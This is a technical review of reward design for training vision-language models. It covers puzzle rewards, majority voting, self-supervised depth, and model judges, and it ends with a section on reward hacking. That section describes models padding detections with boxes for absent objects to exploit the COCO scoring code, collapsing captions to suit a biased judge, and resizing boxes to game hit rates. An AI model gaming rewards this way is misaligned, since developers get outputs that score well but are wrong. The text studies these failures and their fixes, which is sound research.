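Other puzzles need only images. *Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cut photographs into a grid, shuffled the pieces and asked a VLM for the original position of each. The reward is the share of positions the model gets right, plus 0.5 for correct formatting. In a simpler version, the model only has to say where two of the pieces originally were relative to each other. Before training, VLMs did about as well as random guessing on puzzles with two pieces. Afterwards they were nearly perfect and could also handle puzzles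 with three pieces, which they hadn't seen in training. Whether they improved on other visual tasks depended on the size of the puzzle, the type of question and the training images.

The reward for putting pieces in the correct positions can be harsh. Suppose the correct order of four pieces is ABCD. The answer DABC keeps A, B and C in sequence but puts every piece in the wrong place, so it gets 0 for accuracy, while ABDC gets 0.5. Swapping two pieces of clear blue sky also lowers the reward, even though they may look identical.

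*SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) combines a nine-piece puzzle with four others. In the other four, the model has to name the angle by which an image was rotated, pick the crop that comes from the same photograph, pick the crop that fills a gap, or match numbered points between a photograph and a distorted copy. The team generated 591,000 questions from 118,000 COCO images without using the annotations. Training on all five puzzles raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average over 13 visual benchmarks from 54.9 to 58.3, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 58.9 to 62.8.

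The smaller model's results suggest that skill at a puzzle is a poor guide to what the model gains elsewhere:

| Training | Nine-piece puzzles solved | Average over 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 54.9 |
| Ordering pieces only | 31.2% | 56.8 |
| Matching points only | 0.0% | 57.0 |
| All five puzzles | 10.1% | 58.3 |

The model trained on all five puzzles solved a third as many nine-piece puzzles as the one trained only on ordering, but it did better on the benchmarks. It also trained for twice as many steps, so the variety of puzzles may not explain the whole difference. Making a puzzle harder usually helped, but the benchmark average fell when the model had to distinguish rotations in steps of 45 degrees instead of 90, possibly because it became too specialised in the puzzle.

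The gains also varied widely between tasks. On DA-2K, where the model decides which of two points is nearer to the camera, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 61.7%. On OVD-Eval, a detection benchmark, its score rose only from 35.2 to 35.6. Someone who needs a better detector would therefore probably do better with a reward based on annotated boxes than with these puzzles. Annotations also remain useful for choosing the puzzles, since Xie and colleagues compared the puzzles by their effect on annotated benchmarks.

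### Agreement among the model's own answers

A model's own answers can provide a reward even without altered images. In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Rollouts with that answer receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. This works if correct answers tend to match while mistakes differ from one another.

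Vision models often repeat the same mistake, though, and a majority vote then rewards it. Suppose a photograph shows five chairs, one of them half hidden behind a table, and a VLM answers "four" in five rollouts and "five" in the other three. If answers that match the majority receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO therefore gives each wrong answer an advantage of 0.77 and each correct answer −1.29. With a reward based on an annotation, each wrong answer would have received −0.77 and each correct answer 1.29. The vote reverses both signs, so training makes the model more likely to miss the hidden chair in similar photographs.

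More rollouts would make majority voting less reliable when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the correct answer is "five", but the model answers "four" with probability 0.6 and "five" with probability 0.4, "five" wins outright in about 17% of votes with 8 rollouts and only about 4% with 64. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of error in language models: chance variation between small samples, which their method reduces, and bias in the majority itself, which developers generally can't identify without outside supervision. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), also on language models, gives a proof that majority voting pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

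Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most common answer is correct and has a probability of 70%. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and the correct answer has a probability of 30%. Its expected accuracy is 54%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% because it no longer makes occasional mistakes on the first group. However, it now answers all of the other 40 questions incorrectly while receiving the maximum reward for them.

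*TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) uses a related reward on unannotated test images. The first term is the fraction of rollouts that give the same answer, so an answer that appears in five of eight rollouts earns 0.625. The second term subtracts the entropy of the answers, multiplied by a weight, to encourage the model to settle on one. The paper reports average accuracy gains of 24.6% on eight image recognition datasets and 10.0% on eight sets of questions about images.

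This reward differs from majority voting only when there are at least three distinct answers. In the example with the chairs, which has two, the wrong answers earn 0.625 and the correct ones 0.375, and GRPO turns these into the same advantages as majority voting, 0.77 and −1.29. If three answers appear four, three and one times, the second most common answer has an advantage of −0.26 under the new reward and −1 under majority voting. Under the paper's formulas, the entropy term should have no effect, because it is the same for every rollout of an image and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

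On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose by 42.3% after training on only 20 randomly chosen images. Twenty images can't teach a model 1,000 classes, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the training activates abilities the model already had. This would also explain why agreement works well here. If the model usually recognises an object but answers inconsistently, its most common answer is likely to be correct.

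Visual mathematics gives less favourable results. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, applied majority voting to six VLMs of different sizes and tested them on two benchmarks:

| Model | MathVision, before and after | DynaMath, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.8 → 9.6 | 6.8 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.5 → 21.3 | 18.2 → 19.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.8 → 22.8 | 23.6 → 23.7 |
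| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.6 → 40.2 | 35.2 → 37.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 47.8 → 48.2 | 38.6 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 → 51.7 | 48.2 → 46.8 |

The weakest model's MathVision score fell by about a quarter, as one would expect if its majority answer was often wrong. But the strongest model also got worse on both benchmarks, so low initial accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

In more detailed tests on a seventh model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training with majority voting raised accuracy on MathVision from 25.0% to 27.5%, but the model's answers became much less varied. The chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct fell from 66% to 58% on MathVision and from 48% to 37% on DynaMath. Training with the correct answers reduced this chance too, but only to 63% and 43%. When versions trained on three datasets were each tested on charts and on general visual questions, five of the six scores were lower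 than before training.

Rewarding each answer by its frequency, as Singh and colleagues did, hardly helped here, raising accuracy on MathVision from 25.0% to 25.2%. The most common answer to a hard geometry problem is probably wrong more often than the most common name for an object. Wu and colleagues got their best result, 30.9%, by also having a frozen copy of the original model judge each rollout. They acknowledge that the judge's ability may limit further progress.

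Longer training can cause a more complete collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares training language models by majority voting with training them on correct answers. At first, majority voting did as well or better on three benchmarks. As training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, with every combination of training settings tested.

The example with 100 questions explains why accuracy stops rising, but not why it falls. For accuracy to fall, training on one question has to affect the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation of how this happens in language models. All the questions share the same weights, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one question can make it more likely on all of them. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every question, which produces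 perfect agreement. Removing the part of the update that all the questions share prevented this collapse, and restoring that part brought it back. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which training was stable with up to 128 questions but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. More data, which usually makes training safer, may therefore make this reward less reliable.

Varying the input can make mistakes less uniform. *TTRSD* (2026), a method for VLMs, collects answers from several views of the same image before voting. This could help in the example if another view made the hidden chair easier to see. According to the paper, the vote may still be unreliable when every view leads to related errors or when no rollout is correct.

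These experiments use answers that a program can easily compare, such as numbers and class names. Bounding boxes are harder to compare, because two boxes around the same dog rarely have identical coordinates. A developer would have to group them by IoU and decide how much overlap counts as agreement. Even then, if a detector consistently overlooked a small cyclist, its outputs would still agree perfectly.

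### Predicting one video frame from another

Video can be used to check a model's predictions without relying on the model's evaluation of its own output. As a camera moves, nearby objects shift across the image more than distant ones, so the shift contains information about distance. Self-supervised depth training uses this information to train two networks. One predicts the distance of every pixel in a frame, and the other predicts how the camera moved between that frame and the next. A program uses both predictions to calculate where each point should appear in the next frame, then compares the colours at the two positions. The difference in colour is called the photometric loss.

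The match between two pictures is not strictly a reward, because developers can differentiate the whole calculation and follow its gradient directly, without needing to sample and score rollouts. But like a proxy reward, it stands in for what developers actually want, which here is correct distances.

The calculation assumes that only the camera moves. Suppose the camera travels straight ahead by t metres between two frames. A stationary point at a distance of Z metres and X metres to the side appears at x = fX/Z from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. In the next frame the distance is Z − t, so the point appears at x′ = fX/(Z − t). Combining the two equations gives

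$$Z = \frac{t\,x'}{x' - x}$$

At 25 metres per second and 30 frames per second, the camera travels 0.83 metres between frames. A parked car 20 metres ahead, at a point 100 pixels from the image centre, shifts outwards by about 4.3 pixels. A car travelling in the same direction and at the same speed as the camera doesn't shift at all, so the distance that best fits the two frames is infinite.

Other speeds produce errors too. If the car moves forward by s metres between the frames, its new distance is Z − t + s. Putting the resulting position into the formula gives a predicted distance of

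$$\hat{Z} = Z\,\frac{t}{t - s} = Z\,\frac{v_{\text{camera}}}{v_{\text{camera}} - v_{\text{car}}}$$

For a car that is really 20 metres away, with the camera moving at 25 metres per second, the predictions are:

| Other car | Its speed (m/s) | Distance that best fits the frames |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 20 m |
| Ahead, slower | 20 | 100 m |
| Ahead, same speed | 25 | infinite |
| Oncoming | −25 | 10 m |

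A trained network may make smaller errors, because it also learns from parked cars. But *Semantically-Guided Representation Learning for Self-Supervised Monocular Depth* (2020) describes infinite distance predictions as a common failure that leaves holes in the depth map where the moving objects should be. The mistake doesn't raise the loss, because the infinite distance makes the two frames match.

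Even in a motionless scene, the method can't recover distances in metres from the frames alone. Doubling both the camera's movement t and the depth Z leaves every position in the image unchanged, so the same frames fit a car 20 metres away with a camera that moved 0.83 metres, or a car 40 metres away with a camera that moved 1.67 metres. A developer needs another measurement to set the scale, such as the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera.

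One way to handle moving objects is to leave misleading pixels out of the loss. Monodepth2, a depth system by Godard and colleagues, leaves out pixels that don't change between consecutive frames, such as those of a car ahead that matches the camera's speed. As *From-Ground-To-Objects* (2023) points out, this excludes only objects that move at the same speed and in the same direction as the camera. The oncoming car in the table shifts by about 9 pixels, so it stays in the loss and still appears half as far away as it is.

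*Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Klingner, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2020) excludes moving objects by category. A segmentation network identifies objects that can move, such as cars and pedestrians, and the method leaves them out of the loss when they are moving. It also looks for frames in which they are stationary, so that the model can still learn how far away a car is. This covers more kinds of motion, but although the method doesn't need measured distances, its segmentation network learns from annotated images.

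Removing misleading examples can also work, without changing the loss. *Semantically-Guided Representation Learning* trains a depth network on all the available video, removes the sequences where the network predicts infinite distances, and trains a new network on the rest. In the paper's experiments, two rounds were enough to remove all traces of the problem. However, because the filter detects infinite distances, it might miss a car predicted at 100 metres instead of 20.

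Later methods try to give moving objects a correct distance instead of leaving them out. *From-Ground-To-Objects* estimates an object's distance from the point where it touches the ground, which works at any speed but presumably becomes unreliable when something hides that point. *Mining Supervision for Dynamic Regions in Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the distance of each moving object separately, adjusts it to the scale of the stationary scene and uses the result as a training label. It outperformed earlier self-supervised methods on two driving datasets. The method assumes that each object keeps its shape as it moves, which is reasonable for a car but less so for a pedestrian.

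## Can another model act as the judge?

Some outputs have no reference answer and no simple property that a rule could check. A short program can't tell from a picture whether a robot is kneeling, or whether a 200-word description of a street is accurate. Developers can use a second, already trained model to score such outputs. This greatly reduces the need for human labelling, but any mistake the judge makes consistently becomes part of the reward.

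### Comparing a picture with a sentence

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training on images and their captions moves the embeddings of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding t of a sentence and the embedding v of an image:

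$$r = \frac{t \cdot v}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this score to train a simulated humanoid robot. The simulator draws the robot, CLIP embeds the picture, and the controller's reward is the picture's similarity to a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The training used no preference labels or annotations. One of the researchers watched 100 recordings for each task and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for five of the eight tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips, and zero for crossed arms and standing on one leg.

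The robot may have been physically unable to stand on one leg, because its feet are round. The problem with crossed arms was more likely the judge, CLIP. A robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't tell the two poses apart. If so, the correct pose gets barely more reward than standing does, and more training wouldn't help.

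The score also depended on how realistic the picture looked and how well the judge could see the robot. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of recordings. On the same task, more realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

One refinement removes parts of the image embedding that have nothing to do with the task. It uses a second sentence, "a humanoid robot", as a baseline. If s, g and b are the embeddings of the picture, the goal sentence and the baseline, all scaled to length 1, the reward is

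$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \rVert^2$$

where L is the line through b and g, and proj moves s to the nearest point on it. With α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1 only the position along the line counts, so the background has no effect, but neither does any relevant detail that the line fails to capture. For kneeling, intermediate values mostly agreed best with human labels of which pictures showed the pose.

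Later work found more serious problems in tasks where a robot has to make gradual progress. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded a simulated arm correctly pressing a button from above and calculated CLIP-style rewards along the way. The rewards should have risen as the arm approached the button, but they fluctuated and often fell, even near the goal. Two earlier methods for adapting CLIP to robot tasks didn't fix this, and their scores stayed negative throughout. When Zhou and colleagues compared images of five tasks from three camera positions, the embeddings grouped by camera position instead of by task.

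A similarity score can also reward a robot for doing nothing useful. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 for pressing a button, plus 0.05 times the similarity score at every step. If the arm hovers near the button with a score of 0.2, it earns 0.01 per step. After 100 steps, it has earned as much as it would for pressing the button.

To reduce these problems, MARVL retrains CLIP's image network on 500 pictures from different viewpoints, divides each task into stages, and measures movement in the direction from a stage's starting image to its target image. It also estimates a background level θ from the scores in the first 10,000 steps, then passes each score through σ(κ(r − θ)), where κ sets how sharply the reward rises around θ. With θ = 0.25 and κ = 50, for example, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.08 and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.92, so hovering earns much less than progress.

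On eight simulated tasks, MARVL did better than earlier VLM-based rewards and about as well as a hand-written reward with access to the simulator's internal data. But in the main experiments, its reward relied on target images as well as a sentence. The team collected those images by hand, although the paper also describes a way to generate them automatically.

A judge can also turn the picture into text before comparing it with the request. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used this method to tune an image generator. LLaVA, a vision-language model, describes each generated picture, and BERTScore, a text-similarity metric, measures how much of the original prompt the description covers. A correct detail counts toward the score only if LLaVA's description mentions it.

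A false detail could earn credit too. Suppose the prompt asks for six tigers, and the generator draws four and writes "six" next to them. If LLaVA reads the word and repeats it in the description, the reward may rise although the count is wrong. A perception model can't exploit this loophole, because it can't write on the photograph it has to describe, but it can still learn to word its answers in ways that a judge scores too highly.

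### Grading whole answers or single claims

The simplest way to grade a description is to show a VLM the image and the text and ask for a score. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong et al., 2025) tried this with two judges of 3 billion parameters each. The first, UnifiedReward, had been trained on many short captions and gave higher scores to short answers. The model being trained wrote shorter and shorter captions until it produced only ":description". The second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave higher scores to long answers, and the model learned to write long passages that had little to do with the image.

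Xing and colleagues conclude that rewards from such judges are "fundamentally unreliable". *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of their paper, says only that these rewards can be unreliable in practice. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because neither paper tests a large judge in this role.

Breaking an answer into smaller parts makes the judge's task easier. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used this approach to reduce false statements about images. Their method produces AI preference labels, which have the same form as human preference labels but come from a model:

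1. The model in training answers the same question about an image several times.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20".
3. A program turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, and a VLM estimates the probability of each answer.
4. An answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely than "yes".
5. The higher-scoring answer in a pair becomes the preferred one, and the model learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation.

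The whole process runs four times, each time with new answers from the latest version of the model.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of splitting answers by asking people whether the preferred answer in each pair was at least as good as the other. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, LLaVA 1.5, on labels from different sources. Before this training, 54.5% of the model's image descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there.

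| Source of the labels | Pairs on which people agreed | Descriptions with invented objects after training |
|---|---|---|
| 34-billion-parameter judge, single claims | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| 12-billion-parameter judge, single claims | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| 34-billion-parameter judge, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |

Training hardly helped when the 34-billion-parameter judge graded whole answers. A judge about a third of its size did much better by checking one claim at a time. The 66.7% is also less impressive than it looks because ties count as agreement, so choosing at random would score above 50% whenever some pairs are equally good.

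With the full training procedure, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 54.5% to 10.5% on an automatic test. That test covers only common objects, so it can miss a wrong colour or a misread clock. When people checked a different set of 146 answers for any kind of false statement, the share containing one fell less, from 67.1% to 44.5%.

The tuned model nevertheless did better than its judge, which scored 12.6% and 53.4% on the same two tests. Checking a single claim is presumably easier than writing a whole description without mistakes. A 12-billion-parameter model even improved by judging its own answers. False statements in the human check fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. Majority voting also trains a model on its own answers, but it counts how often an answer appears, whereas here the model had to check each claim against the image again.

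In another comparison, 28.5% of LLaVA 1.5's descriptions contained invented objects after training on answers that people had corrected, compared with 10.1% after training on AI labels. This doesn't show that the AI judge was more accurate than people, because the corrected answers came from a small set of other models, whose mistakes differed from LLaVA 1.5's, while the AI labels compared LLaVA 1.5's own answers. Human labels on those answers might have worked just as well, but people would have had to label new answers in every round. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) used the claim-by-claim method to train a family of VLMs.

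The scoring rule itself can favor vague answers because it subtracts a point for each false claim but gives nothing for a true one. "This is a room" therefore gets the maximum score of zero. Yu, Zhang and colleagues limited the effect by discarding some pairs with short preferred answers, until preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average. This removes much of the incentive to write less, though a vague answer can be as long as a precise one.

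### Testing a caption with questions

Xing and colleagues replaced the judge's opinion of a caption with a test of its usefulness. If a caption is detailed and correct, a language model should be able to answer questions about the image from the caption alone.

A large VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, first writes multiple-choice questions and answers for each image. A smaller VLM then tries every question with and without the image. Only questions it answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it are kept, which removes those that can be answered from general knowledge. During training, the captioning model samples several captions, and a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters answers the questions from each caption. Each caption's reward is the share of questions answered correctly. The options are shuffled each time because the language model tends to favour certain positions.

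This method needs no preference labels and no human annotations for the questions. Only the last step of the reward, which compares the chosen option with the stored answer, is verifiable, although the developers describe the whole reward that way. The earlier steps depend on one model to write that answer and another to interpret the caption. The filter also limits what the reward can test, because it removes any question the smaller VLM can't answer from the image.

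Training raised the captioning model's average on 11 benchmarks from 39.9 to 48.3, matching a 72-billion-parameter model. Training with the two 3-billion-parameter judges gave 38.4 and 42.5. However, the benchmarks were scored in almost the same way as the reward. A text-only model answered questions from the captions, and it was a fine-tuned version of the language model that had supplied the reward. Part of the gain could therefore come from captions that suit that particular model.

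In a more independent test, other VLMs were trained on the captions and then answered questions with access to the images. Replacing the captions in two existing datasets with new ones for the same images raised the average score over 12 benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 for one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other. These gains are smaller but better evidence that the captions contain useful information about the images.

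The reward improved accuracy much less than coverage. Yang and colleagues report that the coverage score, which measures how much of the image the captions describe, rose from 59.3 to 73.7, while the factuality score rose only from 79.3 to 80.5. The 72-billion-parameter model had lower coverage, at 69.7, but higher factuality, at 83.8. This fits the way the reward works, since a false statement lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. A caption that mentions a bicycle that isn't in the image loses no reward if none of the questions are about bicycles.

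The rewards in *RLAIF-V* and *CapRL* thus encourage opposite mistakes. Suppose an image contains ten facts worth reporting, with one four-option question about each. A short caption states three of them and nothing false. A long caption states eight of them and adds three false claims that don't affect any question. If the language model guesses whenever the caption doesn't help, the expected scores are:

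| Reward | Short caption | Long caption | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the number of false claims | 0 | −3 | Short |
| Share of questions answered correctly | 0.475 | 0.85 | Long |

The first reward penalises the equivalent of false positives, and the second penalises the equivalent of false negatives. As with boxes, someone has to decide how many false statements are as bad as one omission. This decision is especially important when grading radiology reports, because either error could harm a patient.

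*CapRL++* adds a length reward, meant to keep the model from writing ever longer captions to cover every question. The reward is 1 up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. This discourages extreme padding, but a caption within 2,048 tokens can contain many invented details and still receive the full reward for length.

### Criteria and code written by a model

A judge can also write a list of criteria, called a rubric, before giving a verdict. If training rewards only the verdict, the judge may learn to choose an answer first and then write a rubric that justifies it.

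Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, address this with a method called Proxy-GRM, which trains a judge to write rubrics that another model can use. The judge sees an image, a question and two answers, then writes a rubric, an assessment and a verdict. A second model, the proxy agent, receives the same material and the rubric but not the verdict, and also chooses an answer. The judge's reward is

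$$r = r_{\text{verdict}} + r_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}}$$

The first two terms are 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, and the third is 1 for correct formatting. A well-formatted output therefore gets a reward of 2.5 if both models choose correctly, 0.5 if only one does, and −1.5 if neither does. The proxy agent stays fixed while the judge trains, so the two can't gradually develop a shared code.

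Proxy-GRM still uses preference labels, because it compares both choices with a labelled preference. Qiu and colleagues describe these labels as human judgements, but one of their four data sources is *RLAIF-V*, whose labels come from a model.

The check raised the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 answer pairs, from 72.2% to 75.2%, which means it judged about 38 more pairs correctly. On a second benchmark, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. On a third, the results table shows no change from 82.9%, although the paper's text gives a starting value of 80.6%.

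The rubrics also helped models that hadn't taken part in the training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly in 36.9% of the VL-RewardBench pairs with its own rubrics and in 54.1% with rubrics from Proxy-GRM. But it reached 52.3% with rubrics from a judge trained without the proxy agent, so the proxy agent added less than two points.

Even a rubric that works for other models may not be a good set of criteria. The judge writes it after seeing both answers, so it could include a line such as "the better answer mentions the red umbrella". Any model that followed this line would reach the judge's verdict, and the proxy reward would be high whenever that verdict was correct. Writing the rubric before the judge sees the answers would prevent this, but the criteria would probably be less specific.

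A language model can also write the reward as a computer program. Rocamonde and colleagues cite two such systems from 2023, Text2Reward and Eureka, which work from a structured description of the robot's surroundings. For the button task, a program might subtract the distance between the gripper and the button at every step and add a bonus when the button goes down. Developers can read the program and test it on known cases, which they can't do with a similarity score. The program needs the positions as numbers, which a simulator can supply, but extracting them from a photograph is itself a perception task.

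### Do larger judges give better rewards?

Model judges are often defended on the grounds that their mistakes will become rarer as the models improve, but one experiment suggests that a judge can improve for some time before its reward becomes useful. Rocamonde and colleagues tested four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task. Agreement with human labels rose steadily with size, but only the largest model taught the robot to kneel, with a success rate of 100% compared with zero for the other three. The result comes from one task and two training runs per model.

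The 2026 evidence supports a more limited version of this claim. Qiu and colleagues trained their judge with proxy agents of different sizes and compared its accuracy on VL-RewardBench:

| Proxy agent | Accuracy of the trained judge |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| General model, 3 billion parameters | 72.3% |
| General model, 7 billion parameters | 73.7% |
| General model, 32 billion parameters | 74.0% |
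| 7 billion parameters, trained to follow rubrics | 75.2% |

Larger general models helped, but training the 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples helped more than switching to a model four times its size. One reason may be that the proxy agent also sees the image and both answers. A strong general model can therefore choose correctly even with a poor rubric, which makes its choice less informative about the rubric's quality. On another benchmark, using the smallest model as the proxy agent reduced the judge's accuracy to 76.5%, lower than with no proxy agent.

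When the team trained the specialised proxy agent further, rewarding it only for correct verdicts, the judge's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 73.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such training can teach a model to reach correct verdicts through faulty reasoning, so it follows the rubric less faithfully.

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is also weak evidence of how well a judge will work as a reward. Training keeps shifting the model's outputs towards whatever the judge scores higher, including answers that no benchmark contains. Rocamonde and colleagues call their rewards "remarkably robust" when the VLM is large enough, but they leave a direct study of this optimization pressure to future work. They also recommend that developers independently monitor any agent trained on automated feedback.

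## How do vision models exploit a flawed reward?

Some developers argue that a fixed rule prevents reward hacking, including Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), who in *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* reward a VLM for matching a known answer instead of using a neural reward model. The argument has some merit, because a learned judge has biases that nobody wrote down, such as the one that led a captioning model to output only ":description". Developers can at least read a rule before they train on it.

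The claim is most plausible for the simple reward that Zhou and colleagues use. Their model answers questions with one correct answer, and it gets 1 if both the answer and the format are right and −1 otherwise. On a multiple-choice question, the model can do little to exploit this reward except guess. Even so, it learned only what the reward counted. It could call four tools, including an object detector and a depth estimator, but in an early version of the training it used them less and less, probably because it could often answer without them. In a later version, the team first trained the model to imitate 1,500 examples of tool use generated with GPT-4.1. Neglecting the tools wasn't hacking, since the developers mainly wanted correct answers. But a list of bounding boxes can be wrong in many more ways than a single answer, so a scoring rule can miss more of the possible errors.

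### Boxes for objects that aren't there

Shen and colleagues found a loophole in COCO's official evaluation code, the standard code for scoring object detectors. They trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM to find every object that matched any description in a list. The images came from D³, a dataset with full-sentence descriptions and human annotations. Each prompt also included one to three descriptions from other images as decoys. The reward was mAP, calculated with the COCO code.

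That code skips any category that has no annotated object. This does little harm on a whole test set, because almost every category appears in some image, and false boxes from all the images lower that category's score. A reward, however, has to score one image at a time. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog, a red umbrella and a bicycle, but the photograph shows only the dog. A model that draws one perfect box around the dog gets an mAP of 1, and it still gets 1 if it adds boxes for an umbrella and a bicycle, because the code ignores both. Reporting an object that may be absent can therefore raise the reward but never lower it, so the model does best by reporting everything in the prompt.

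When the reward was average precision at an IoU of 0.5, training made outputs much longer, especially without a KL penalty. Shen and colleagues also show an output that repeats the same boxes many times and still earns a high reward. This is probably because false boxes barely lower average precision once they rank below the correct ones, a property that Pinto and colleagues used deliberately.

The team then tested the models on COCO images, with all 80 category names in every prompt:

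| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| Imitation | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Reward: average precision at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 |
| Reward: mAP with a penalty for extra boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 |

Training on mAP therefore lowered mAP in testing. The formula was the same, but a false bicycle detection lowered the score only in testing, because some other image contained a real bicycle. The extra boxes didn't find more objects. Recall fell by half a point and precision by ten points.

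The last row shows the repair, which multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks when the model reports too many boxes:

$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{true count}}{\text{predicted count}}\right) \times mAP$$

If an image contains three real objects and the model predicts fifteen boxes, the factor is 3/15, or 0.2. Even if the fifteen include a perfect box for each object, so that mAP is 1, the reward is 0.2 instead of the 1 that three perfect boxes alone would get. With this factor, mAP rose to 21.1 and precision to 67.3, according to the paper's tables (its text gives 57.6 for precision). On OVDEval, a harder detection benchmark, the model scored 25.5 before training, 21.7 after training on plain mAP, and 31.0 after training with the factor. The model also began to reason about which objects were present before drawing boxes, though the paper doesn't measure how much this helped.

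The repair is incomplete because the factor compares only the total numbers of predicted and true boxes. It stays at 1 when the model predicts too few boxes, so only mAP penalises missed objects. It also does not penalise false boxes unless the total exceeds the true count. If a photograph shows three dogs and the model finds two of them, it can add an imaginary bicycle without penalty, since that makes three boxes for three objects.

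The price of a false box also varies with the scene. For a model that has found everything, one extra box halves the reward on an image with a single object, but takes away only 9% on an image with ten. A model trained this way has good reason to be cautious when it sees few objects. Shen and colleagues do warn that the penalty makes the model more conservative and may slightly reduce recall. In their results recall still rose at every model size, but by less than precision:

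| Model size | Gain in precision | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 19.7 | 7.8 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16.8 | 1.1 |

This test probably understates the cost of caution, because the team had removed categories with more than ten annotated boxes.

Repairing the reward wasn't always enough to get a good result. When the team trained on COCO's short category names instead of the D³ descriptions, apparently with the same repaired reward, mAP fell to 12.6, again below the untrained model. They suspect that one-word labels such as "car" gave the model too little to reason about, but they didn't test this separately.

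Repeated boxes aren't always a sign of reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues' model already produced duplicates after imitation, before any reward training. Chaybouti and colleagues found that a small detector with 70 million parameters also repeated itself after imitation and never ended its list. Just 500 training steps with their reward, which counts missed and false objects, raised its F1 on COCO from 14.3 to 59.6 without a separate step to remove duplicates. The evidence that the reward is at fault is stronger in Shen and colleagues' experiment, because the outputs grew longer during reward training and stayed short when the team changed the reward.

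### Boxes of the wrong size

Some reward rules for locating objects ignore the size of the box a model draws. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models may shrink their boxes to a single pixel or expand them to cover the whole image, because this raises their hit rate. The better extreme depends on how a hit is defined: a one-pixel box does as well as a perfect one if only the centre has to lie on the target, while a box around the whole image always succeeds if the box has to contain the target. The reward for GUI-G1, a model the survey covers, includes a penalty on box size.

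In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used a reward with this kind of gap and checked whether their model exploited it. The model looks for forgeries in chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina, since image editors can now add a convincing lesion to a scan or remove a real one. It draws a box around the suspicious region, explains what is wrong, and gives a verdict. The team made the forgeries, so instead of drawing the reference boxes by hand, they could use a program to find the altered region by comparing each forged image with its original.

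The reward for the box depends on coverage C, the share of the forged region that the box contains:

$$C = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{forged}|}{|\text{forged}|}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(C - \tau)}}$$

Here k sets how sharply the reward rises, and τ sets the coverage at which it rises. A box around the whole image is useless but has a coverage of 1. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to the right has a coverage of 0.8, so it gets a lower reward.

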